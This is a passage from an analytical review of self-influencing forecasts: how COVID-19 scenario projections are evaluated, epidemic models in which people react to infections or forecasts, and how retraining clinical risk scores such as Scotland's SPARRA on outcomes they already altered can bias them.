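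These scores don't measure how much the projections helped. Two rounds were right to warn of a resurgence from the Delta variant, though they got its timing and size badly wrong. Two later rounds informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022. If those projections increased vaccination, they changed the epidemic mainly through vaccine uptake. The scenarios already specified uptake, so they allowed for this effect in a way that a single-number forecast would not have.

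### Separating a wrong scenario from a wrong model

A projection can miss because its scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about that scenario. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, write the difference between projection and outcome as a sum:

projection − outcome = (projection − what the scenario would have produced) + (what the scenario would have produced − outcome)

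The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the error from the scenario. Suppose a model projects 800 admissions in a state if 50% of people get vaccinated, but only 40% do and the state has 810 admissions. If 50% coverage would have produced 650 admissions, the model was 150 too high, and low uptake added 160. The errors nearly cancel, so the projection looks accurate, but an official who trusted the model would underestimate how much a vaccination campaign could reduce admissions.

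The figure of 650 can't be observed, so evaluators have to estimate it or work around it. Howerton and Lessler compared three ways to do this in a simulated epidemic with 50 locations, where they knew the right answer.

- Evaluators can grade only the scenario closest to reality, as the 2023 evaluation did. This was systematically biased, because even the closest scenario differed from what happened and the method blamed the difference on the model.
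- They can rerun each model with the real vaccine coverage, measure its error in each location, and estimate how the error varies with coverage. This recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons.
- They can use the differences between locations to estimate what would have happened at 50% coverage, and compare the projection with that. This succeeded in 10 of 20 comparisons.

Howerton and Lessler nevertheless prefer the last method in most cases. Rerunning a model requires its owners to ignore everything they have learned since, and they have an incentive not to. Howerton and Lessler would grade the closest scenario alone only when nothing else is possible. The Hub's scores above therefore contain an unknown amount of scenario error, and Howerton and colleagues found signs of it in 2023. If the models had been accurate and the right scenarios had been selected, those scenarios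 should have scored best, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons.

The simulation favored the better methods by using perfect data and models with nearly the right structure. It also drew each location's vaccine coverage at random. In reality, more residents of a state may get vaccinated because of an alarming projection. Coverage would then be highest where the model had overestimated most, and an evaluator who treated coverage as unrelated to the model's error would get a biased answer.

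Whether an error counts as the model's or the scenario's is partly a matter of convention. The Delta rounds correctly bracketed how easily the variant spread but still had the worst scores of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was partly because vaccine protection faded faster than expected. An evaluator could count that as a model error or as a scenario assumption that nobody thought to vary. Howerton and Lessler recommend deciding this when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can choose the more flattering answer later.

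### Scenario projections since the emergency

Policy has caused fewer surprises in recent seasons, but projections have still missed the shape of the epidemic. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) reports projections for three viruses that ranged from 31% fewer hospital admissions than the year before to 55% more, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the combined peak but missed the separate waves of COVID-19. Such a wide range may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it does little to help a hospital decide how many nurses to hire.

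For 2024–25, nine teams from the Hub compared three vaccine policies (no recommendation, one for high-risk groups, and one for everybody aged six months or more) at two rates of viral evolution. They projected that, at the faster rate, recommending the vaccine for high-risk groups would prevent about 76,000 hospital admissions over the year, and extending the recommendation to everybody would prevent another 28,000. They published the results in June 2024, before officials recommended the vaccine for everybody.

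*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) later compared these projections with what happened. The 95% ranges for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of the real figures. But the largest wave came in August, while every scenario had its main peak in winter. Loo and colleagues argue that this error doesn't undermine the projections, because they were meant for comparing policies.

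That defence is reasonable for some errors. If a model overestimates admissions by 20% under every policy, it still gives the right percentage reduction. The defence is weaker for an error in timing, because the vaccine became available in September, after many people had gained immunity from the summer wave. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to overestimate how many admissions vaccination would prevent, though they expect the percentage differences between policies to remain accurate. This can't be checked directly, because nobody observed the same year without a vaccine recommendation.

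CDC had the opposite experience in 2025–26. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the peak came within a week of the projected date but was smaller than the modelling projected. The outlook used two scenarios, one with a variant that moderately evaded immunity and one without. No such variant became common, so conditions were close to those assumed in the second scenario, and a wrong variant assumption can't explain the whole error. CDC suggests several other causes, including immunity from a large summer wave, milder disease and less complete reporting. If reporting was less complete, part of the apparent error was in the data.

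The Hub's 19th round came closest to a full conditional forecast, because its scenarios differed only in what officials might do. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) combined two eligibility rules with two starting dates and added a scenario with no vaccination, for the year to April 2026. Vaccinating high-risk groups from mid-August would prevent about 90,000 admissions compared with no vaccination, and including everybody eligible would prevent another 26,000. Starting in late June would prevent 15,000 more, but the 95% range runs from 3,000 extra admissions to 33,000 fewer. An official could therefore draw a fairly firm conclusion about whom to vaccinate, but not about when to start.

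## Modelling how people respond to an epidemic and to its forecasts

A conditional forecast can give a figure for each order a government might issue, but people also protect themselves without orders. In the first wave of COVID-19, according to *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026), voluntary precautions added to the effect of official measures and helped lower and delay the peak. Models that leave out such responses tend to overestimate. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that Imperial College's model and many others that simulate transmission substantially overestimated deaths, even within four weeks, probably because people and governments reacted as conditions got worse. Some modellers therefore include these reactions in their models.

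### An epidemic in three equations

The standard epidemic model divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the removed (R), who have recovered or died and can no longer catch or spread the disease. Three equations give the rate at which each share of the population changes:

dS/dt = −aSI

dI/dt = aSI − bI

dR/dt = bI

The contact rate, a, sets how quickly infected people infect susceptible ones, and the removal rate, b, sets how quickly infected people recover or die. New infections are proportional to the susceptible share of the population, S, times the infected share, I, because each infection requires contact between a susceptible person and an infected one. The infected share grows while aS is larger than b and shrinks once S has fallen enough to make aS smaller than b.

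Record and Pershing set a to 1 and b to 0.1, so one infected person would infect ten others in a wholly susceptible population. If the contact rate never changes, the share infected at the peak is

1 − (b/a) × [1 + ln(a/b)] = 1 − 0.1 × 3.30 = 0.67

About two-thirds of the population would be infected at the same time.

### Letting the contact rate respond

To let people react, Record and Pershing added a fourth equation, in which the contact rate moves towards a target, K, at a speed set by r:

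da/dt = ra(1 − a/K), where K = 1 − 0.8I²

The target contact rate is the normal rate of 1 when nobody is infected, and would be 0.2 if everybody were. A second version of the model replaces I in the formula for K with the forecast peak, so people react to a peak that hasn't arrived yet. The model continually recalculates this forecast from the current contact rate.

When people responded quickly, the peak was about 8% lower in the first version and about 12% lower in the second. If people reacted to current infections, a response speed below about 0.1 made no noticeable difference. At that speed, people take about ten time units to respond, which is about when the epidemic would peak without any response, so they changed their behaviour too late. If they reacted to the forecast, the same speed produced most of the reduction, because they started while few people were infected.

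Record and Pershing also made the forecast wrong on purpose, multiplying it by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Overestimates lowered the peak further and underestimates raised it. If people respond instantly, the equations give these peaks:

| What people respond to | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Current infections | 61.5% |
| An accurate forecast of the peak | 59% |
| A forecast 60% too high | 49% |
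| A forecast 60% too low | 66% |

The accurate forecast comes true because people who expect a peak of 59% reduce the contact rate to about 0.72, which produces that peak. When the forecast is an overestimate of 78%, the actual peak is 49%. Record and Pershing acknowledge that this raises a difficult ethical question about exaggerating on purpose.

### Results that follow from the assumed curve

Much of this would happen with any curve on which people become more careful as the number rises. An overestimate lowers the peak because people cut their contacts more when they expect a worse epidemic. Responding to the forecast works better than responding to the current count because the forecast is higher until the epidemic is close to its peak. Record and Pershing themselves say that their definition of K is the reason responding to even a bad forecast is better than not responding.

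The size of the effects also depends on the curve. With a tenth of the population infected at once, the target contact rate is less than 1% below normal, and with 60% infected it is only 29% below. Real populations cut their contacts much more sharply in 2020, when a far smaller share was infected. If people in the model went straight to the minimum contact rate of 0.2, the peak would be about 15%. The figures of 8% and 12% therefore don't indicate what a published forecast could achieve.

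As evidence for a downward curve, Record and Pershing plot infections in various countries against an index of government restrictions. But the index measures official policy, and people's contacts may have changed by more or less than the rules required. The threshold in response speed is a more robust result, because a sharp threshold appeared with every set of parameters they tried, though at different levels.

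### Two responses that models merge

Record and Pershing use one curve for how people respond to the epidemic and to its forecasts, so a forecast that 60% of people will be infected has the same effect as 60% being infected today. Real people might ignore a forecast while everyone they know is healthy, or distrust whoever made it. They might also take a forecast more seriously than the official case count.

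If people respond only to the disease, a forecaster can include their response in the model, and publishing the forecast won't change the outcome. If they also respond to the forecast, the forecaster has to look for one that will still be correct after they respond. Past data may not show which situation applies. When alarming forecasts appear just as hospitals are filling up, as the Imperial College projections did in 2020, fitting a model to the data can't establish whether people reacted to the forecasts or to the situation in hospitals.

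Most modellers have concentrated on the disease. *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour* (D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 models in which behaviour changes in response to the simulated epidemic. In 89% of them, people react to widely available information about the state of the epidemic, such as cases, hospital admissions or deaths. The review classifies information by whether it is local or global and by whether it includes beliefs as well as observed indicators, but it has no separate category for forecasts.

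### What people do when they learn about infections

For *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013) recruited 106 people to play a game in which a virtual disease spread among the players. In each of 45 rounds, healthy players learned what share of players had been infected in the previous round, then chose whether to give up some points to protect themselves for one round. The points determined the value of a gift card.

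Players were more likely to protect themselves when the reported share of infected players was higher, and this response strengthened over time. In round 10, a rise of ten percentage points in reported infections increased the chance of self-protection by 4 to 5 points. By round 20 the increase was 9 to 11 points, and by the end it was over 20. Players also showed fatigue when infections were steady at 20%, with the chance of self-protection falling by 6 to 10 points every ten rounds, but at 40% the chance rose over time. A fixed curve like K can't reproduce the strengthening response or these changes at steady infection levels.

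Economic theory predicts that players will protect themselves whenever infections exceed some threshold and take the risk otherwise, but most players didn't follow this rule. That is mildly encouraging for forecasters, since a correct forecast is more likely to exist when people respond gradually. But the players risked only part of a gift card, and about a third of them rarely clicked a button. The game counted not clicking as taking the risk.

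In a real epidemic, people's behaviour can follow public attention to the disease more closely than infections. Fenichel, Kuminoff and Chowell (2013), in *Skip the Trip*, studied 1.7 million US Airways flights from April 2008 to March 2010, a period that included the swine flu pandemic. They counted passengers who had paid for a ticket but didn't fly, and adjusted for weather, price, season and other influences. Missed flights rose slightly with Google searches for "swine flu", which closely tracked news coverage, but not with reported cases. They estimated that concern about swine flu explained 0.34% of missed flights during the epidemic.

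The evidence for this small effect is weak. Its p-value in the main analysis is 0.072, above the usual cut-off, and the association disappears when the analysis uses the current week's searches instead of a two-week average. The absence of a response to cases is still a problem for the many models in which cases drive behaviour. If people change their behaviour in response to the news, these models would need to predict news coverage.

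Neither study measured the response to a forecast. The game reported past infections, and news about swine flu could have contained case counts, predictions or both. *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency* notes that researchers have run many experiments on how information affects vaccination intentions, distancing and mask-wearing. Information about a risk need not include a forecast of the epidemic, however. To isolate the effect of a forecast, a study has to vary the forecast while infections stay the same, as the rounding at Niagara Health did for waiting times. Epidemic modellers who want to include this effect mostly have to assume its size.

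### Similar fits from different behaviour

Even people's response to the disease itself is hard to infer from an epidemic curve. D'Agnese and colleagues found that modellers usually estimated behaviour from infections or deaths and seldom used data on behaviour itself. Few tested their results against independent data.

In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) fitted three models to weekly deaths in the first COVID-19 wave in nine places, including London, New York and Bogotá. The first model uses Google's mobility data to set the contact rate, the second moves susceptible people in and out of a cautious group, and the third lowers the infection rate as reported deaths rise. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the cautious-group model was the most probable in four places and the mobility model in the other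 five. In forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the two models without mobility data often did as well as the mobility model, or better.

In Santiago de Chile, the three models fitted the deaths with broadly similar errors but gave very different estimates of how contagious the virus was. The mobility model estimated that one infected person would infect 4.2 others in a wholly susceptible population, while the other two put the number at about 1.8 and 1.9. In the three-equation model with no change in behaviour, the higher figure gives a peak with 42% of the population infected at once, and the lower ones give 11% to 13%. A planner who wanted to know what would happen if people stopped being careful would therefore get very different answers depending on the model. None of the three separates voluntary caution from obedience to orders, so an official can't use them to estimate how much a new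 order would add.

*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* argues that when standard models leave out changes in behaviour, they misestimate both how easily a disease spreads and how many people it eventually infects.

Fitting a model to past data is a weaker test than forecasting. *Incorporating endogenous human behavior in models of COVID-19 transmission* (Hamilton, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 92 studies of models with built-in behaviour. Modellers fitted the model to data in 68% of the studies but compared its forecasts with what happened in only 25%, sometimes just by eye. Thirty-eight studies compared versions with and without the behavioural response, but only four of those fitted both versions to real data. The forecasts that modellers checked matched the data well, though a modeller whose forecasts failed would have had less reason to publish the comparison.

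### Forecasting tests in 2026

Three models from 2026 have been through more demanding tests. All the tests used past or simulated outbreaks, in which nobody had seen the forecasts, so they can show whether a model anticipates how people respond to disease and policy, but not what effect publishing its forecasts would have.

**Hospital admissions in four states.** Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, use a version of the standard model with an extra group for people who have caught the disease but can't yet spread it (the "exposed", hence SEIR). A share of the population, x, complies with distancing, and transmission is proportional to 1 − x. Compliance grows when it pays better than non-compliance:

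dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from complying − payoff from not complying)

The payoffs depend on how many people are infected. When infections fall, people can lose their reason to comply, and a second wave may follow.

The team estimated the payoffs from hospital data for the first year of COVID-19 in Texas, Arizona, California and Colorado. They then compared forecasts of infections with those from a seasonal model in which nobody complies. After 120 days of training data, the typical error changed as follows:

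| State | Change in error, 60-day forecast | Change in error, 90-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In the first three states, the seasonal model forecast a rapid decline and missed the resurgence. In Colorado, the seasons alone produced a second wave, so including behaviour added little. The comparison gives the behavioural model an advantage, because Hong and colleagues fitted four of its payoff parameters to each state's record but took the seasonal model's parameters from the literature. A rival model that also had parameters fitted to the record would have made a stronger test.

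The estimated payoffs are less reliable than the forecasts. In one simulated test, the fitted curve followed infections closely, but the errors in the four payoff parameters totalled 3.6, compared with a combined size of 4.15 for the true values. The model also has no separate term for government orders, so any effect they had shows up as a change in people's incentives.

*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a baseline transmission rate by separate factors for policy, media coverage and compliance. If policy reduces transmission by 30%, media coverage by 10% and compliance by 20%, the rate falls to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about half, of its baseline. The model learns from case data how compliance depends on risk, but compliance cannot fall when risk rises and can change only gradually. Because compliance depends on current risk and policy and not on elapsed time, the model has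 no direct way to represent the fatigue that Chen and colleagues observed.

The team tested its method on COVID-19 aboard the Diamond Princess cruise ship, influenza in a British boarding school in 1978, and COVID-19 in Illinois schools. They compared it with three SEIR models, two purely data-driven methods and two hybrids of neural networks and equations. The team's method had the lowest error on the ship and in the boarding school, and came second in Illinois to an SEIR model in which people react once cases pass a threshold. Its lead was decisive only in the boarding school, where its error was 3.7 cases against 9.8 for the next best method. The ship and boarding school records cover just 14 days each, so there was very little to forecast. In Illinois, where the team compared horizons of 7, 14 and 28 days, a neural network did better at short range but lost its advantage at 28 days.

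In a further test, the training data contained only mild restrictions and a strict lockdown began on day 21. The error of Wang and colleagues' model rose by 53%, compared with 120% for an SEIR model with a policy term and 1,142% for the neural network. The last figure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the neural network started from the lowest error. A model with a term for lockdowns also has an advantage in a test of how well models predict the effect of a lockdown.

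**Simulated contacts in France.** *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the response curve with a language model. This model is given diaries in which French people listed their contacts before the pandemic, along with the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and predicts which contacts each person would keep. These predictions set how much different age groups mix in an epidemic model, which projects hospital admissions for the following week. The projected admissions go back to the language model, and the cycle repeats.

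Simulated people therefore respond to the system's own projections as if they were the latest hospital figures. The model does not represent anyone reading a forecast and deciding whether to believe it.

Mao and colleagues made forecasts one to four weeks ahead from each of 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020, using GPT-4o mini. Their average weighted interval score was 1,298 (lower is better). The same epidemic model scored 2,443 when it used contacts estimated from mobility data and held at their latest level, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. The best statistical method did equally well one week ahead, so the benefit came at longer horizons. Their 95% ranges contained 96% of outcomes, compared with 71% to 83% for the other methods.

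The largest errors came from forecasts made just before France's second lockdown. The system held restrictions constant, so it overestimated contacts and admissions. When the team supplied the restrictions that France later imposed, the average error was about 3% at one week and 22% at four. These results are projections rather than forecasts because they take the policy as given. The system also projected 46% more admissions over four weeks if France had kept its late-October measures instead of locking down. Nobody can check this figure against real admissions, because France did lock down.

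The language model's training data may also have covered the French epidemic. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and found that revealing the episode made little difference to the results. This is reassuring only if the model had not already identified the episode from the other details, because otherwise revealing it would have added no information.

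## Updating a risk model that clinicians already act on

Epidemic modellers can try to build people's responses into their equations, but developers of patient risk scores often simply refit an outdated score to newer records. Those records describe patients whose doctors had already seen the old score. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) called this naive updating in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The new model is trained on outcomes that the old score has altered, as if nobody had acted on that score.

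### How an update can undo good care

Suppose 1,000 patients share a risk factor, such as a long list of recent prescriptions, and 30% of them would have an emergency admission within a year without extra care. A model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, so it flags all of them. Their family doctors (GPs) arrange extra care, which halves the risk to 15%, and 150 patients are admitted instead of 300. The health service then retrains the model on that year's records. In those records, only 15% of patients with the risk factor were admitted, so the new model flags none of the 1,000. The extra care stops, and 300 patients are admitted the following year.

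The 15% figure is a correct estimate of the risk to patients whose GPs receive a warning about them. But a GP deciding whether to arrange extra care needs to know the risk without that care, which is still 30%.

Updating a risk score can leave patients worse off than if the score had never existed. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. It concerns pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. A group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, in which doctors already give some of them aspirin. A risk score prompts doctors to give it to nearly all of them, and the risk falls to 2%. The refitted score then puts the group's risk at 2%. Reassured, doctors stop giving aspirin even to women they would have treated without the score, and the risk rises to 70%.

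### What repeated updates do

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write *f* for the risk that patients face when no score exists, and *g* for their risk when doctors have a score and act on it. Only the first version of a score estimates *f*, although doctors think that later versions do too. The second version estimates *g* as it was while doctors were using the first, the third estimates *g* under the second, and so on.

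*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* shows that a risk score's predictions may alternate between two values or settle on one over a series of naive updates. In the example of 1,000 patients above, they alternate between 30% and 15%. They can settle when doctors respond gradually, for the same reasons a retrained bed forecast can.

Retraining can settle on a score that is accurate but worse for patients than the original. In another example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a group's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat more of the group when the score is higher. Retraining might settle at a score of 30%, which leads doctors to treat half the group, and 30% of patients then have the event, as predicted. If doctors treat patients in proportion to the score, the original score of 50% would have led them to treat 83% of the group. Only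 about 17% of patients would then have had the event, which is 13 fewer in every 100 than at the settled score.

A better model can also lead to a worse successor. Suppose the first model had been cruder and had flagged only 400 of the 1,000 patients. Those 400 would have had 60 admissions and the other 600 would have had 180, or 24% overall. A model retrained on those records would estimate the risk at 24%, above the cut-off, and flag all 1,000. The more accurate first model prevented more admissions in the year it was used, but the records from that year made the risk factor look harmless.

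### Scotland's emergency admission score

Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which estimates each person's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. About one Scottish resident in 14 has such an admission in a year. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for around 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a project page by some of the score's developers. Any GP can see the scores with approval under data protection rules. GPs can offer high-risk patients closer follow-up, but they don't have to take any particular action.

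The agency introduced version 3 in 2012 and never refitted it. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. GPs had access to version 3 throughout those years. If they used it to prevent admissions, version 4 was fitted to outcomes that version 3 had improved, and it will underestimate the risk to the patients who benefited. Version 3 had much less of this problem, because earlier versions covered under 30% of the population.

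Nobody knows how large the effect is. The records don't show which decisions GPs made because of a score, and there has been no recent period without scores for comparison. The effect could be small, since many GPs may never have looked at the scores.

Version 4 ranks patients slightly better than version 3, with an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.781. Even a small difference matters across a whole country. Among the 50,000 people with the highest version 4 scores, about 4,000 more went on to have an emergency admission than among the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to version 3, because when a GP acted on a high version 3 score and kept the patient out of hospital, that outcome counted as a version 3 error.

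In principle, a GP could act on version 3's score and then on version 4's. Version 4 would then be estimating the risk that remains after GPs have responded to version 3, which is what its training data describe. Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. If version 3 puts a patient's risk at 30% and version 4 puts it at 15% because of past care, the GP sees 30% and the care continues.

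Doing this somewhat reduces both discrimination and calibration, a loss that Liley and colleagues describe as mild. Part of the calibration loss may not be a real drawback, because they compared the scores with recorded outcomes. If GPs had already prevented some admissions, a score that correctly gave the risk without extra care would look too high.

Using the higher score has drawbacks, though. If a new treatment had halved a group's risk since 2012, version 4's estimate of 15% would be correct, but GPs would still see 30%. Random errors also push the score up. When the true risk is 20% and the two versions give 18% and 22%, the GP sees 22%. Each further update under the same rule would add another chance to overestimate, and no patient's score could fall below version 3's. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who include three of version 4's developers, say the method doesn't generalise to other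 scores.

It is unclear what GPs now receive. Version 4 had yet to be deployed in October 2024, according to the paper on it, and Villegas (2024) reported in *Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care* that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting the new version to health professionals. An April 2026 copy of the Vallejos Group's page still described version 4 as a replacement for version 3 that "will be soon deployed", but the page may be out of date. It doesn't mention the higher-of-two rule, and if version 4 replaces version 3 without that rule, patients face the risk the rule was meant to remove.

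### A simulation of retraining in intensive care

Nobody has measured the damage from naive updating in a working hospital, so the most detailed evidence comes from a simulation. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) trained models on records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in Boston and New York. They then changed some of the recorded outcomes to represent doctors acting on a correct warning and preventing the harm.

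They ran three scenarios. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the published results:

| What the hospital does | What gets worse | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The retrained model | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model | 8% to 15% of specificity |
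| Uses both models at the same time | Both models | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model leaves unflagged. An earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the simulation in more detail. In the retraining scenario, the team divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, used it in the next, altered the outcomes, retrained the model and repeated the process. They always set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

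When doctors prevented just 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Of every 100 patients who would survive, the original model wrongly flagged 56 and the retrained one 73. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as the 1,000-patient example suggests they would.

That is a surprisingly large loss from so few altered outcomes, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk, to represent neglect by staff who trusted the model too much. If 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths removes four or five deaths from the records, and neglect adds about four. The added deaths are among patients who look fairly healthy,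 so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must flag many more people.

Averages over all rounds of retraining also suggest that prevented deaths were not the only cause of the drop in specificity. Average specificity fell by 20% when doctors prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and by 31% when they prevented half. If prevention were the only cause, a tenfold increase in it would probably have made a bigger difference. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model with little or no neglect, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

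In the second scenario, the mortality model performed worse even though it had never been used. Of the 1,074 deaths in the New York training records, 404 occurred within 72 hours after a kidney injury. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented 18 of these deaths at the lowest success rate and 185 at a success rate of 50%. A hospital's first mortality model could therefore have the same problem if another team had already installed a kidney injury model.

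The third scenario is less informative because its result follows largely from an assumption. It assumed that when staff acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed enough to make the other model's prediction invalid. This affected about 1% of predictions at low rates of use, and more than half when staff acted on 75% of correct warnings. A hospital can avoid much of this loss by recalculating every prediction after a change in treatment.

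Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs for the first two scenarios. One added an input to the model that recorded whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, and the other dropped patients from the training data if staff had done so. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance. Dropping patients also removes many of the sickest ones, whose data are the most useful for learning to recognize high risk. Both repairs require a record of which predictions staff acted on, and the team urged hospitals to start keeping one.

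A diagnostic model does not have this problem, because it estimates whether a patient already has a disease, and later treatment cannot change that. But it can still affect the training data for other models if it moves some patients to the front of the queue and they do better as a result.

### When retraining helps

A 2026 study by Williams, Sinha and colleagues, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, suggests the opposite. They trained a model to predict whether an emergency department patient will need admission, using what a nurse records when the patient arrives. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years.

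| | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily error in beds | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

Retraining cut the bed error by nearly half. The two schedules did about equally well, so the hospital would have gained nothing by retraining more often. The model that was never retrained had a higher AUROC in the test years than in training, even though its bed forecasts had become much worse. A manager who watched only AUROC would have seen no reason to update it. Most of the decline in forecast accuracy came between 2020 and 2022, and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first big wave of COVID-19.

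This result is compatible with the intensive care simulation because the two studies examined different causes of drift. Williams and colleagues ran their models on old records, so no doctor or bed manager saw the predictions and the models could not have changed any outcome. All the drift came from outside the models. Vaid and colleagues studied the effects of a model's own use. Retraining corrects outside drift but can worsen the changes caused by the model's use, and a model in live use may face both at the same time.

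The admission model might do fairly well even in live use. Its main purpose is to estimate how many beds managers will need, and opening a bed has less influence on whether a patient needs admission than an early warning has on whether a patient dies. Opening beds would still have some effect on admissions if doctors admitted more people when beds were free.

Not every model needs retraining soon. Liley and colleagues trained a version of their Scottish model on data from around May 2014, and its performance didn't decline significantly when they tested it at five dates up to May 2017. Scores that they calculated once and never updated did get less accurate, because people's health changes. A health service can therefore recalculate everyone's score each month from fresh records without changing the model, which delays the problem of naive updating. These tests ended before the pandemic,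 and the Perth results suggest that a longer test might have gone differently.

### Telling outside drift from feedback

Suppose the recorded risk for patients with some risk factor has fallen from 30% to 15% since a model came into use. As with the bed forecasts, the records alone can't show whether the model or something else, such as a new drug, caused the fall. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, without further information or assumptions, data on patients whose doctors used the model can't reveal what the risk would have been without it.

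The most reliable further information is the risk among similar patients whose doctors did not see a score:

| Risk with the score in use | Risk without the score | Explanation | Figure the new model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | Outside drift | 15% |
| 15% | 30% | Feedback | 30% |
| 15% | 22% | Outside drift of 8 points, feedback of 7 | 22% |

The comparison is less reliable if the two groups differ in other ways. GPs who never open the scores may have healthier patients, or may be too busy to give anyone extra care.

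Without such a group, an analyst has to rely on weaker evidence. Feedback can't explain a decline that began two years before the model was introduced. Its effects should also be concentrated among the patients the model flags. An analyst can check this by comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off, as with the Mayo Clinic's crowding alerts. A new drug, by contrast, would have helped both groups. This comparison isn't possible for a score like SPARRA, which has no fixed cut-off.

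Changes in the patients themselves are a sign of drift caused by something other than the model. In Perth, the mix of complaints that people brought to the emergency department changed a great deal for reasons unrelated to the predictions. But a model can also change its own inputs. SPARRA uses past emergency admissions to predict future ones, so an admission that a GP prevents this year also lowers the patient's score next year.

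### Hold-out sets

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* suggests three ways to update a score safely. Developers can record every action that doctors take and model its effects. They can specify in advance what doctors must do at each score, so that the effect is predictable. Or they can keep a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody sees the score, and retrain the model only on those patients.

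The first method requires knowing how much the risk score influenced each decision, as well as which treatments patients received. A surgeon may decide against an operation partly because of the score and partly because of how the patient looks, and no record shows how much each contributed. The second method takes decisions away from doctors. In Britain it would also bring the score under the rules for medical devices, which is one reason developers there often offer scores for information only. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a hold-out set may be the only workable choice until health services keep much better records.

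A health service can't use patients who received a score but no extra care as a hold-out set, because doctors had reasons for not giving them extra care. Suppose the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 30% include 500 frail people with a risk of 40% and 500 robust people with a risk of 20%. The model can't distinguish between them, but a GP who meets them can, and gives the extra care to the frail. The 500 who go without have a risk of 20%, so a model trained on them would underestimate the group's average risk of 30% by a third.

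The untreated group also differs from patients under ordinary care, because doctors without a score would still have treated some people on their own judgement. In a true hold-out set, doctors lack only the score and can still give any treatment available to other patients.

### How many patients to hold out

A larger hold-out set gives a more accurate new model, but more people go without a score. Suppose that going without a score adds *a* to a patient's risk, compared with having a perfect one. Suppose also that a model trained on *n* patients is imperfect in a way that adds *b*/*n* to the risk of everyone who uses it. In a population of *N* people, where *N* is much larger than *n*, the number of extra cases is about

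*an* + *bN*/*n*

This is smallest when *n* = √(*bN*/*a*). The best hold-out size therefore grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a hold-out set only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size of hold-out set for ASPRE, a real risk score for pre-eclampsia. They considered a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, or 400,000 between five-yearly updates. They assumed that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk and that it cuts their risk by 37%, far less than in the exaggerated example. The best hold-out set had about 12,700 pregnancies, or 3% of the total. They recommend taking these from the end of the five years so that the new model learns from recent data.

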